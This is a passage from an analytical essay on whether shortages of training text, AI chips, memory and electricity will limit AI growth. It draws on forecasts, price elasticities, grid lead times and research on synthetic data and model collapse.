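
The Anthropic payment settled a claim over pirated books, so it is not a market price for training rights. The judge ruled that training on books could be lawful, but that the company had no right to build a library from pirated copies. Other disputes continued, including a lawsuit The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023.

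No company could pay these prices for a whole dataset. If a book has 100,000 words, $5,000 is five cents a word, and 100 trillion words would cost $5 trillion. Companies pay this much only for small amounts of unusually good or recent text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that everything ever posted on Reddit comes to about 600 billion tokens, which is 4% of what Meta used for Llama 3.

Total spending is another test of whether data has become the main constraint. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues noted that leading companies spent far more on computing than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. It has not reversed, since the known licences, settlements and payments to experts come to a few billion dollars a year at most, a small fraction of what the same companies spend on chips and data centres.

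### Closing the web

Website owners have meanwhile made free text harder to collect. Shayne Longpre and his colleagues examined the best and most heavily used web sources in three large training datasets. Nature reports that the share of this text that owners told AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) not to collect rose from under 3% in 2023 to between 20% and 33% in 2024. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

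These restrictions can make text scarce without reducing how much of it exists, much as China's quotas did with rare earths. They probably hurt newcomers most, because an established developer can keep using pages it copied years ago and a large one can buy a licence. Longpre expected academics to suffer more than companies because academics have less money. The usual instruction telling crawlers to stay away is only a request, so a crawler can ignore it.

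AI may also be reducing the supply of new public writing. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, with similar Russian and Chinese sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to those sites. By the end of 2025, Stack Overflow was getting over 90% fewer new questions each month than at its peak.

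This is the case where text most resembles a fishery. Reading a page leaves it intact, but a chatbot trained on Stack Overflow gives programmers less reason to write there, and nobody owns the future answers that are lost. The comparison is limited because many of the missing questions still exist in private conversations with chatbots, which some AI companies can train on but which are unavailable to competitors and the public. The loss is tiny in tokens, but it matters more for subjects that change quickly, such as a new programming language, where old answers are of little use.

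The web as a whole may not be growing much either. Villalobos and colleagues note that the number of pages in Google's index had varied for about a decade without a clear upward trend. Old pages disappear as people add new ones, and Google may also limit what it keeps.

### Progress through 2026

If a lack of text had been holding AI back, improvement should have slowed by now. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most people had expected too little progress. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, the best score was 2% before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. By September 2026 it was 94%. Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had expected 32% by the end of 2026.

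In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Mathematics is a favourable case because its answers can be checked, which lets developers make almost unlimited practice material. Results there are weaker evidence about tasks that depend on taste or judgement. Revenue is broader evidence, since customers pay for all sorts of work. By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, while the best professional forecasters had expected $90 billion by December. Todd also finds that pre-training was still producing gains, as were reinforcement learning and giving models more computing time per answer.

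This rules out the popular version of the forecast, in which a lack of data would halt AI progress by the middle of the decade. It doesn't show that text is plentiful, since progress might have been even faster with more of it. Epoch AI's researchers never quite predicted such a halt, but headline writers did. Fortune ran O'Brien's article under a headline about a possible "disaster for Google and Meta".

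### Failed, held and not yet due

The 2022 estimate of how much high-quality text existed was wrong, and so was the date that depended on it. The claim that cheap data would run short has held up much better. Developers now pay for expert work and for some writing they used to take for free, and they put much of their effort into methods that need less text. Sutskever largely agreed with Ferguson and Levin on this point. Sutskever was right that adding more web text would stop being enough, but his stronger claim that pre-training would end had no date and has not yet come true. Ferguson and Levin were right that spending would produce new kinds of data, but not that the volume would come close to that of the old web.

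The median date in the 2024 forecast is still more than a year away. On the forecast's trend, the largest training dataset would now contain about 130 trillion tokens, a little over a third of the usable stock. Villalobos told Nature that even ten times as much text would delay exhaustion by only about three years, so a modest error in the estimated stock would make little difference to whether the forecast proves right.

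The forecast may still be impossible to judge in 2028, because the companies most likely to reach the limit do not publish how much text they use. Datasets might also stop growing well before they include all the usable text, if developers get better results by spending their computing on reinforcement learning. That would resemble a peak in oil demand, with much of the resource left unused. Outsiders would then have to work out whether developers had changed methods because good text was scarce or because they had found something better. The price of ordinary web text would help, since it should rise if text was scarce and otherwise stay low.

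## Forecast shortages of AI chips, memory and electricity, 2023 to 2026

Forecasters worried about computers' electricity use long before they worried about AI training data. In a May 1999 Forbes article, *Dig more coal—the PCs are coming*, the columnist Peter Huber and the consultant Mark Mills estimated that the internet used 8% of American electricity and that all computers and chips used 13%. They thought it "reasonable to project that half of the electric grid" would be powering the digital economy within a decade.

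### Half the grid for the internet

*Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints Huber and Mills's article along with the first objections to it. Huber and Mills assumed that a typical PC and its accessories needed 1,000 watts and that the average user was online for 12 hours a week. That works out to 624 kilowatt-hours a year, but they put the figure at about 1,000, and they thought business users were online for longer. They then assumed at least 100 million devices on the internet, each using hundreds to thousands of kilowatt-hours a year, and arrived at a total of 290 billion.

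Jonathan Koomey pointed out in *Rebuttal to Testimony on 'Kyoto and the Internet'* (2000) that a PC and monitor actually drew 150 to 200 watts. He worked at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where researchers had studied office equipment for years. In *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), he and his colleagues had already replaced Mills's assumptions with measured data, which cut the estimate of the internet's electricity use by a factor of eight. Their fuller count in 2000 covered all office, telecoms and network equipment, including the electricity used to manufacture it, and came to about 3% of American electricity, compared with Mills's 13%.

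National electricity statistics also cast doubt on the forecast. For computing to grow from 13% to half of electricity use in ten years while other uses stayed constant, total consumption would have had to rise by 74%, or 5.7% a year. Koomey noted that electricity sales had grown by 2.6% a year from 1985 to 1995 and by only 2.1% a year since then, while the internet was spreading. He conceded that these totals alone could not settle the matter for several more years.

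Amory Lovins, a campaigner for energy efficiency, explained that more computers need not use much more electricity, because manufacturers were making each device more efficient, both to save money and to keep the chips from melting. He also complained that Mills's sponsor, the Greening Earth Society, existed to promote coal. That was a good reason to check Mills's numbers, but they were wrong because of the wattage he assumed.

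People kept citing the 8% figure anyway. George W. Bush used it in his presidential campaign, and the journalist Robert Bryce found it in reports by investment banks. *The Computer and the Dynamo*, in American Scientist, searched for the figure's origin and traced every lead back to Huber and Mills. By 2010 data centres used about 2% of American electricity, according to a presentation by NASEO, the association of state energy officials. This excludes home and office computers, so it is not quite the same measure, but it is far below half.

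Bryce later defended Huber and Mills in *Dig More Coal. The iPad is Coming*, and data centres have since become a large source of new demand. But growth in the 2020s does little to vindicate a forecast for 2009. Huber and Mills overestimated demand for electricity, whereas White and Hubbert had underestimated the supply of oil. A power company that believed Huber and Mills would have built more power stations than it needed.

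### How large a training run could be by 2030

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published by Epoch AI in August 2024, estimated the largest training run that each of four possible limits would allow by 2030. Computing for the largest runs had been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, the largest run in 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as training GPT-4 took. The paper counted chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip at the time.

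| Limit | Supply available by 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked American sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the computer | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

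The last row is a limit on training speed. Data must pass through a model's layers in order, and each update to the model must wait for the previous one, so beyond a certain point adding chips does not make training faster.

Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible, and that power would run short first, followed by chips. The power calculation started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which used 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts each, including cooling and other equipment, they needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to save another factor of two, and the run to last three times as long:

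5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 200

Two hundred times 27 megawatts is 5.4 gigawatts, which Epoch AI rounded up to 6. It expected American data centres to have 90 gigawatts of power by 2030 and ordinary computing to need 60, leaving 30 for AI. The largest company might have a third of that 30 and devote 80% of its share to one run, which gives about 8 gigawatts.

The margin between 8 and 6 gigawatts is small. Epoch AI assumed that ordinary computing would grow by 8% a year, the low end of the forecasts it cited. At 11%, the high end, the same calculation leaves about 5.5 gigawatts for the largest run. A later Epoch AI study found that AI's power use was split about equally among training, experiments and serving users. If a company could spare only a third of its capacity for one run, it would have just over 3 gigawatts. But cloud companies can move capacity from ordinary computing to AI if AI pays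 better, and developers can pay for new power stations.

Growth has been on schedule so far. Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The run forecast for 2030 would be 400 times as large. At fourfold growth a year, reaching that size would take 4.3 years from Grok 4's release in July 2025, or until late 2029. Companies disclose little about their training, so there may have been larger runs.

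Chips look less likely to be the limit than they did in 2024. By Epoch AI's ratios, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations needs about 22 million H100 equivalents. The world had 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the latest yearly growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold. If that growth continued and one developer could use a fifth of the world's capacity, it would have 22 million H100 equivalents in early 2028.

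The largest known AI data centre, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity. To reach 6 gigawatts by mid-2030, the largest site would have to grow by roughly half every year, or developers would have to train across several sites. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still considered growth to 2030 likely, but listed shortages of chips or energy, loss of investor confidence and tighter regulation among the most credible reasons it might slow.

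### The processor shortage of 2023

After ChatGPT appeared, companies ordered far more H100 processors than Nvidia could deliver. The main bottleneck came after the processor was made, in advanced packaging, which connects it to adjacent stacks of fast memory chips called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC, the Taiwanese company that does most of this work, had too little equipment for it. In September 2023 its chairman, Mark Liu, said TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' needs and expected the shortage to last around a year and a half.

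The shortage began to ease sooner than that. In February 2024, analysts at the bank UBS reported that the wait for an H100 had fallen from 8–11 months to 3–4 months.

Buyers were short of AI chips in 2023 even though supply was growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold that year, compared with 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Waiting lists were long because demand had grown even faster than output, not because output had stalled.

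The easing did not last. In January 2026, Alderson's *The coming AI compute crunch* predicted a severe shortage because programmers had started using AI agents, which work through long tasks and consume far more tokens than a chatbot. By May, developers were complaining about usage limits on AI services, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. TSMC had said it would spend up to $56 billion that year to expand, but customers were still asking for more.

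Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the two sides. The chips in use could produce about 3.4 times as many tokens each year, while demand at current prices seemed to be growing about tenfold. Epoch AI gives wide ranges for both, and the top of its range for supply is five times the top of its range for demand. Starting from that ratio, demand catches up after

t = ln 5 / ln(10/3.4) ≈ 1.5 years

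Even if supply started at a hundred times demand, the most favorable combination of the two ranges, demand would catch up in about 4.3 years. As with the exhaustion-time formula, a large initial surplus adds little time when the growth rates are so far apart. The researchers warned that their demand figures were very uncertain. They expected AI use to continue after demand overtook supply, with the best models becoming more expensive and everyday users moving to smaller ones, which were improving quickly.

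The technology analyst Benedict Evans called the shortage transitory in *Ways to think about token pricing*. He argued that sudden demand from software development alone had caused it, and that at least a trillion dollars of new data centres was on the way. His point about supply has some support, since Epoch AI later found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year because newer chips suit that work particularly well. That is faster than the 3.4-fold growth in the May estimate, but less than half of tenfold.

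### Memory prices in 2026

By 2026 memory was the scarcest component. DRAM is the memory a computer uses while it is running, and HBM is an expensive kind of DRAM. AI data centres need a lot of both. According to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), a Chinese report on figures from the research firm Counterpoint, cloud companies used to install one general-purpose processor for every four AI chips and now install one for every two. The extra processors use ordinary DRAM, the kind in laptops and phones.

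DRAM makers' revenue was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while their shipments, measured in bits, rose by only about 4% (TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*). Two other reports support the revenue figure. TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) gives $41.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025, and Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) gives $192.6 billion a year later, an increase of 365%.

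These numbers give a rough supply elasticity. Revenue is price times quantity, so if revenue was 4.69 times as high and shipments 1.04 times, the average price was 4.69/1.04, or 4.51 times as high. For changes this large, economists compare logarithms instead of percentages:

elasticity = ln 1.04 / ln 4.51 ≈ 0.039 / 1.506 ≈ 0.03

The calculation, which implies that a 10% rise in price would bring in only 0.3% more memory, mixes two periods. According to 钛媒体's *机构：三季度全球DRAM营收逼近2000亿美元，同比大增369%* (2026), the 369% compares the quarter with the same quarter of 2025, while the 4% compares it with the previous quarter. For flash memory, which stores files when the power is off, *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record* (Choi, 2026) gives both figures for both periods.

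| Memory and period | Revenue | Shipments | Implied price | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM, mixed periods | × 4.69 | × 1.04 | × 4.51 | 0.03 |
| DRAM, one year, if shipments grew 4% every quarter | × 4.69 | × 1.17 | × 4.01 | 0.11 |
| Flash, one year | × 5.00 | × 1.14 | × 4.39 | 0.09 |
| Flash, one quarter | × 1.23 | × 1.06 | × 1.16 | 0.39 |

About 0.1 over a year is therefore a better estimate than 0.03, but it is still very low. At the flash figure of 0.09, the price would have to almost triple for memory supply to rise by 10%.

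The last row shows why even the better figures are approximate. Supply should respond less in three months than in a year, yet the quarterly figure is four times as high. Much of the memory that reached the market that quarter came from decisions that manufacturers had made long before, so it was hardly a response to that quarter's prices. The same is true of part of the yearly growth, so the real response was probably smaller than 0.1. The figures also have a downward bias, because HBM uses more silicon per bit than ordinary DRAM, and a maker that responds to high prices by switching production to HBM may produce fewer bits in total.

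A change in the mix of products can't explain the price rise, because HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell. TechRadar also reports that the contract price of one common type of chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

With supply nearly fixed, AI companies got more memory mainly by outbidding other buyers. Shipments of phones and PCs fell by about 20%, and TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* reports that buyers are switching to modules with less memory to save money. Samsung earned a record profit overall, but its phone division lost money. Sam Altman of OpenAI said it was "quite terrible" that so much of the world's limited DRAM sat in personal computers. After a backlash, he said people had taken the remark out of context.

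### Why memory makers build slowly

Memory makers can increase output somewhat at existing plants by upgrading to processes that fit more bits on each piece of silicon. They need new plants to increase it much further, and Counterpoint does not expect the main ones to start production until 2028.

Memory makers also have reason to hesitate before building new plants. According to Counterpoint, server memory peaked at about $1 a gigabit in the previous boom, in 2018. Prices later fell to 20 or 30 cents, and in 2023 Samsung's chip division lost almost 15 trillion won, about $11 billion. The average price is now $1.90. A company that approves a plant at that price will have to sell its output at 2030s prices, the same risk a rare-earth miner takes by investing during an export restriction.

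Long-term contracts shift some of this risk to the buyers. American cloud companies have signed multi-year agreements, and Evertiq reports that price ceilings in such agreements cover nearly half of the memory bought by these companies and others. The ceilings are one reason price rises are slowing. TrendForce expected the price of ordinary DRAM to rise by another 10% to 15% in the last quarter of 2026.

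Suppliers expect memory to stay scarce into 2028 and beyond. Hardly anyone in the industry forecasts a fall in prices soon, although the chairman of Transcend, which makes memory products, expects prices to level off. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns that memory makers would have excess capacity if several plants opened at about the same time and AI spending had slowed by then.

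High prices are already attracting competitors, as the high price of tin once brought in Brazilian miners. *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026) reports that the Chinese company CXMT increased its share of DRAM revenue from 5% to 9% in a year. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct production costs, was 89.5%. Margins that high rarely last once rivals can add capacity. A glut by 2030 therefore seems quite possible, but its timing depends on AI demand, which forecasters have recently been bad at predicting.

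### Data centres and the American grid

The insurance broker Howden has calculated that power to American data centres has grown by 19% a year since 2000, while the grid's capacity has grown by 2% (Arshad, *A ‘mismatch in timing’*, 2026).

The 19% is hard to reconcile with older measurements. Data centres took about 5% of grid capacity in 2025, which at Howden's rates implies about 0.5% in 2010, but they used about 2% of the country's electricity that year. Capacity and use are different measures, but that seems unlikely to explain a fourfold gap. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that data centres used 1.9% of electricity in 2018, so their share had barely changed in eight years. Most of the rise is recent, and the laboratory projects a share of up to 12% by 2028.

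Comparing 19% with 2% also overstates the problem in 2025, because the percentages apply to very different amounts. Data centres took up 5% of the grid, so a 19% increase in their demand was a little under 1% of the grid, or about half of the new capacity. Rob Gramlich of the consulting firm Grid Strategies similarly attributes about half of the growth in demand to data centres and the rest to electric cars, heating and factories. At the same growth rates, data centres alone would need all the new capacity by about 2030.

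Howden also calculated that data centres would have to get up to 58% of their power from outside the grid by 2030, about 110 gigawatts, if their share of the grid stayed at 5%. The growth rates by themselves give a similar figure:

1 − (1.02/1.19)⁵ ≈ 54%

This forecast works like a fixed-stock forecast, except that it assumes a fixed share instead of a fixed stock. The grid does not have to hold data centres to 5%, and Howden itself considers that much private power unlikely.

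The grid expands slowly because planners have to make sure that thousands of connected parts will work together. American power projects that opened in 2025 took a median of five years to go from requesting a connection to operating, according to *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Data-centre developers usually ask to be supplied within two years. Utilities are also out of practice at expanding the grid, because they had spare capacity left from the 1980s and 1990s and demand then hardly grew for about 25 years. Huber and Mills had expected demand to soar during that period.

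Electricity shortages are more likely to delay data centres than to cause blackouts, because utilities generally refuse to connect customers they can't serve reliably. Developers have to wait, or accept a connection that the utility can interrupt when the grid is under strain. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50% to 60% of data-centre projects to take longer than the one or two years developers hope for.

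### Private power and who pays for the rest

Developers who do not want to wait for grid power are building their own supply, often with gas turbines. The industry calls this "bring your own power", and some states now require it. On-site gas is a backstop technology for grid power, but developers may have to wait for turbines too. GE Vernova, a leading American turbine maker, said in 2025 that it had sold nearly all the turbines it could make through 2028.

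AI companies can afford expensive electricity better than most buyers, because chips cost them much more than power does. In 2024 Epoch AI expected that by 2030 the power equipment for a training run would cost about 40% as much as the chips. If the price of that equipment then doubled, a company spending $100 on chips would pay $180 in total instead of $140, or 29% more. A company whose computing budget triples every year can absorb that increase, which an aluminium smelter could hardly do.

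Other electricity customers pay part of the cost of data centres' growth. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University studied four American grids and found that data centres paid only $3.12 billion (38%) of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused in 2025. They estimated that data centres had raised wholesale electricity prices by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and by almost 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth. Wholesale power makes up 30% to 50% of a household bill, so a 20% rise would add 6% to 10% if suppliers passed all of it on. The costs fell most heavily on poorer and rural households.

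Utilities now ask developers for more money in advance, in case a project falls through and the power lines built for it are useless. This is sensible given how wrong the 1999 forecast was, and it also moves some of the risk from households to the companies that want the power.

On 3 November 2026, American voters rejected data centre development in 40 of 41 local measures. In a survey that summer, 61% of adults opposed new data centres in their area. The votes bind only the places that held them, and people are most likely to demand a vote where a project is already unpopular, so the results don't show that developers will be unable to build elsewhere. But they do add political limits to the physical delays. A company can buy turbines to avoid waiting for a slow utility, but turbines often increase local opposition.

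### Halted, slowed or more expensive

None of these shortages has halted the growth of AI. The computing capacity companies add each quarter is still growing about 2.5-fold a year. In one quarter of 2026, Broadcom doubled the computing power of the AI chips it shipped for Google. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, through the memory shortage and the queues for power.

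The processor shortage of 2023 slowed growth, since Nvidia would have sold more chips if TSMC could have packaged them. Growth in new capacity has since dropped from sixfold a year to 2.5-fold, but shortages do not explain the whole drop, because sixfold growth started from a small base and could not have continued for long. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a pause between two generations of Nvidia chips.

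The memory shortage has mainly made AI more expensive, and buyers of phones and laptops have borne much of the burden. Electricity shortages have delayed some projects and, if Burke is right, will delay more than half. This must slow growth somewhat, unless developers start extra projects because they expect delays. Nobody has measured how much faster growth would have been with a better grid.

The limits on chips, memory and power all make growth more expensive. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was about to exceed the cash their businesses brought in. The companies can borrow the difference for a while, but lenders will want to see profits.

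The leading developers also cannot outgrow the world's supply of AI computing for long. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of it in 2025. If their computing grew fourfold a year, the rate at which Anthropic's spending is rising, while the world's grew 2.6-fold, a 25% share would reach 100% in a little over three years, in 2028, when the main new memory plants are due to open. After that, they could keep up their pace only if chip production sped up. Epoch AI thinks this would require dramatic economic changes, since AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

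## How far the precedents carry over to data, chips and electricity

Text can be reused after training, so the limit on text is a cap on the size of a dataset, which is much less threatening than a mine running out of ore. Developers who reach the cap can keep training models on the same text with better methods. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls about 2.5-fold a year, partly because newer methods get more out of the same text, though nobody knows how much of the fall this explains.

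Chips differ from minerals because manufacturing usually gets cheaper with practice, while miners have to move on to poorer ore. In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time total output doubled. If chips followed the same rule and total output doubled every nine months, a unit of computing would get about a quarter cheaper each year. But buyers benefit from lower production costs only when factories can meet demand. Memory prices rose about fourfold in 2026, even though memory makers were gaining experience throughout the year.

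Electricity does not run out either, but equipment and permits limit how fast the supply can grow. It is also expensive to store, so data centres have no reserve comparable to the oil that governments released when the Strait of Hormuz closed. Greater efficiency has not stopped electricity use from growing, a pattern Jevons described for coal. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the power needed for each AI task is falling at a rate unmatched in the history of energy, yet projects that data centres will use twice as much electricity by 2030.

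### How much time a doubling of supply buys

The largest difference is the speed of growth. Suppose yearly use is C and grows at a continuous rate g, and supply can support use of S a year. Use reaches the limit after

T = ln(S/C) / g

Doubling S adds ln 2/g to this time, however large S was. For a stock that people use up, as in the exhaustion-time formula, the gain is slightly smaller. If use grows 2.4-fold a year, g is ln 2.4, or 0.875.

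If use grows at 3.5% a year, the rate Jevons assumed for coal, doubling the supply delays the limit by about 20 years. The delay is 4 years at 19% a year, the figure Arshad gives for power to American data centres, and 0.8 years at 2.4-fold a year, the growth rate of training datasets. When growth is that fast, even a very large error in the estimated supply makes little difference. The Club of Rome's figure for oil reserves was about seven times too low. A sevenfold increase in supply delays the limit by 57 years at 3.5% growth, but by only 2.2 years at 2.4-fold growth.

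New supply takes years to arrive. Copper mines take an average of 17.5 years to go from discovery to production, according to S&P Global (2026). *From Discovery to Delay* (Manalo, 2026) gives an average of 16 years for mines of all kinds, and nearly 30 for those that have been through feasibility studies but are not yet operating. For chips, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that upgrading an existing factory takes two years and building a new one takes four to five. Large gas turbines take more than five years from order to delivery, according to Noble's *5 year waits and rising costs*. Power companies wait two to three years for cables and up to four for large transformers, according to an IEA industry survey.

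| Input | Growth in use | Time bought by doubling supply | Time needed to add supply | Growth in use during that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A metal, at Jevons's rate | 3.5% a year | 20 years | 17.5 years (copper mine) | 1.8-fold |
| Power for American data centres | 19% a year | 4 years | 4 years (transformer) | 2-fold |
| Power for American data centres | 19% a year | 4 years | 5 years (large turbine) | 2.4-fold |
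| New AI computing capacity | 2.5-fold a year | 9 months | 2 years (factory upgrade) | 6-fold |
| New AI computing capacity | 2.5-fold a year | 9 months | 4 to 5 years (new factory) | 40- to 100-fold |

A mining company that starts looking for ore when demand is half of supply will finish roughly in time. But if the trend continued, a chip factory planned today would open when demand was at least 40 times as large as it is now. High prices can still bring in new supply, as they did for oil and tin, though it may arrive years after buyers needed it.

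Lead times matter less when companies order in advance or find quicker ways to expand. New chip factories take four years or more, but AI computing has grown 2.5-fold a year because manufacturers upgraded old plants and AI companies outbid the makers of phones and PCs for the output. Expanding this way becomes harder as AI's share of production grows. Developers can also add power sooner by installing several small turbines, which have lead times of 18 to 36 months, instead of waiting for a large one.

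Turbine makers are expanding, though much more slowly than their customers would like. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reports that GE Vernova plans to raise its yearly output from 20 gigawatts in 2026 to 30 in 2030, or about 11% a year. It already has 116 gigawatts of orders and reservations, nearly six years' work at the 2026 rate. Noble, who manages turbine research at the Electric Power Research Institute, says that factories and skilled labour are the constraint. He recalls that the dot-com boom left the industry with too much capacity, which may partly explain the makers' caution. In an interview for S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), an executive at another large manufacturer put delivery times at five years.

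### Whether money runs out first

Growth at these rates would have to slow even if chips and power were plentiful, because investors have to fund it. Epoch AI argues that they will pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide whether to continue, rather than risk a thousandfold expansion at once. Each tenfold increase also adds about a year to the lead time, since a company that could once rent chips now needs a new data centre, and later a new chip factory. By this estimate, a company on OpenAI's path would own a trillion dollars' worth of computing in about 2035 instead of 2030.

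The slowdown has not begun on the schedule Epoch AI expected. Its analysis, based on spending up to mid-2025, had OpenAI's computing growing 2.2-fold a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. The argument that growth must eventually slow is still hard to dispute. Anthropic is spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, and four more years of fourfold growth would take that to about $10 trillion, roughly a third of the current US economy.

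So a shortage may slow growth that was going to slow anyway. Slower growth would also make any given supply last longer. If the computing used for training grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, the best dataset size would grow about 1.6-fold a year, and doubling the supply of text would delay a shortage by 18 months instead of 9 or 10. Villalobos and colleagues noted of their own forecast that datasets could not keep growing at the historical rate even if text were unlimited. The Club of Rome's table was wrong partly because use grew at about half the assumed rate, and anyone who dates an AI shortage by extending today's growth could make the same mistake.

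The limits on money and materials are linked. When shortages make memory and turbines more expensive, investors have more reason to refuse to fund expansion. Outsiders might then see a loss of confidence and miss the shortage behind it.

### Whether synthetic data is a backstop

Synthetic text easily meets two of the conditions for a backstop technology, because it can be produced in large quantities and at a known cost. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes using a small model to rewrite web pages as tables, tutorials, maths problems and lists of questions and answers. With 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the model could produce 486 billion tokens in about six days. At that speed, 100,000 chips could produce 400 trillion tokens, roughly the whole usable stock of public text expected for 2028, in five days. If each chip rents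 for $2 an hour, this would cost about $24 million.

It is uncertain whether model-generated text can replace human writing. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later models were worse at predicting real text and began to produce strange errors. The researchers called this model collapse.

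Part of the cause is sampling. If one sentence in a million mentions a certain rare disease, and a model writes a million sentences to train its successor, the chance that none mentions the disease is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. If none does, later models can't learn about the disease from that text, though common subjects take much longer to disappear.

Shumailov and colleagues also found only minor damage when they kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse did not occur when each generation added synthetic text to the real text instead of replacing it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight different definitions of collapse, some of which contradict one another. They argue that the most alarming results rest on the assumption that developers throw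 away all their real data after every round, which no sensible developer would do. They still consider the loss of rare cases a real danger.

The theoretical dispute continues. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and says that even a small share of it can cause collapse. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes earlier work on "strong model collapse", in which a small synthetic share keeps the error above a certain level however much data the developer adds. That limit need not ruin a model, but it would be a serious defect in synthetic data as a backstop, because a backstop is meant to let growth continue.

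Experiments closer to commercial practice are more encouraging. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models. Given a large enough dataset, models trained on one-third rewritten and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster than those trained on ordinary web text alone. Rewritten text by itself was no faster than ordinary web text. Textbooks that a model wrote from a few keywords did worse, and mixtures containing them showed some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts.

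Niklaus and colleagues also found that mixtures worked best. On their average test score, web text alone earned 13.8, synthetic tutorials alone 12.3, and an equal mixture of the two 14.3. Synthetic maths problems scored 15.2 even alone. Variety in the synthetic text mattered more than neatness. One model followed instructions perfectly but began 7,619 of 10,000 maths exercises with the same word, and a messier model produced better training data.

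Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, tested the case that matters most for the forecast, in which a developer has only a tenth of the text it wants. Their system rewrote the available text, checked the rewrites against the original, and concentrated on material the model had not yet learned. The rewritten text was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much new text as repeating the original was. In one test, when they stopped rewarding faithfulness to the source, the gain fell from 5.2 times to 2.1.

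If gains of 3.4 to 5.2 times carried over to the leading models, they would delay the text limit by 1.4 to 1.9 years at 2.4-fold annual growth. But they may not, since these experiments used models with at most 2 billion parameters, and Kang and colleagues found that synthetic text seemed less useful as models got larger. A shift to sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, could also cancel the gain. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that such models may need about 240 tokens per parameter instead of 20. The best dataset size for a given amount of computing would then be √12, or about 3.5, times as large.

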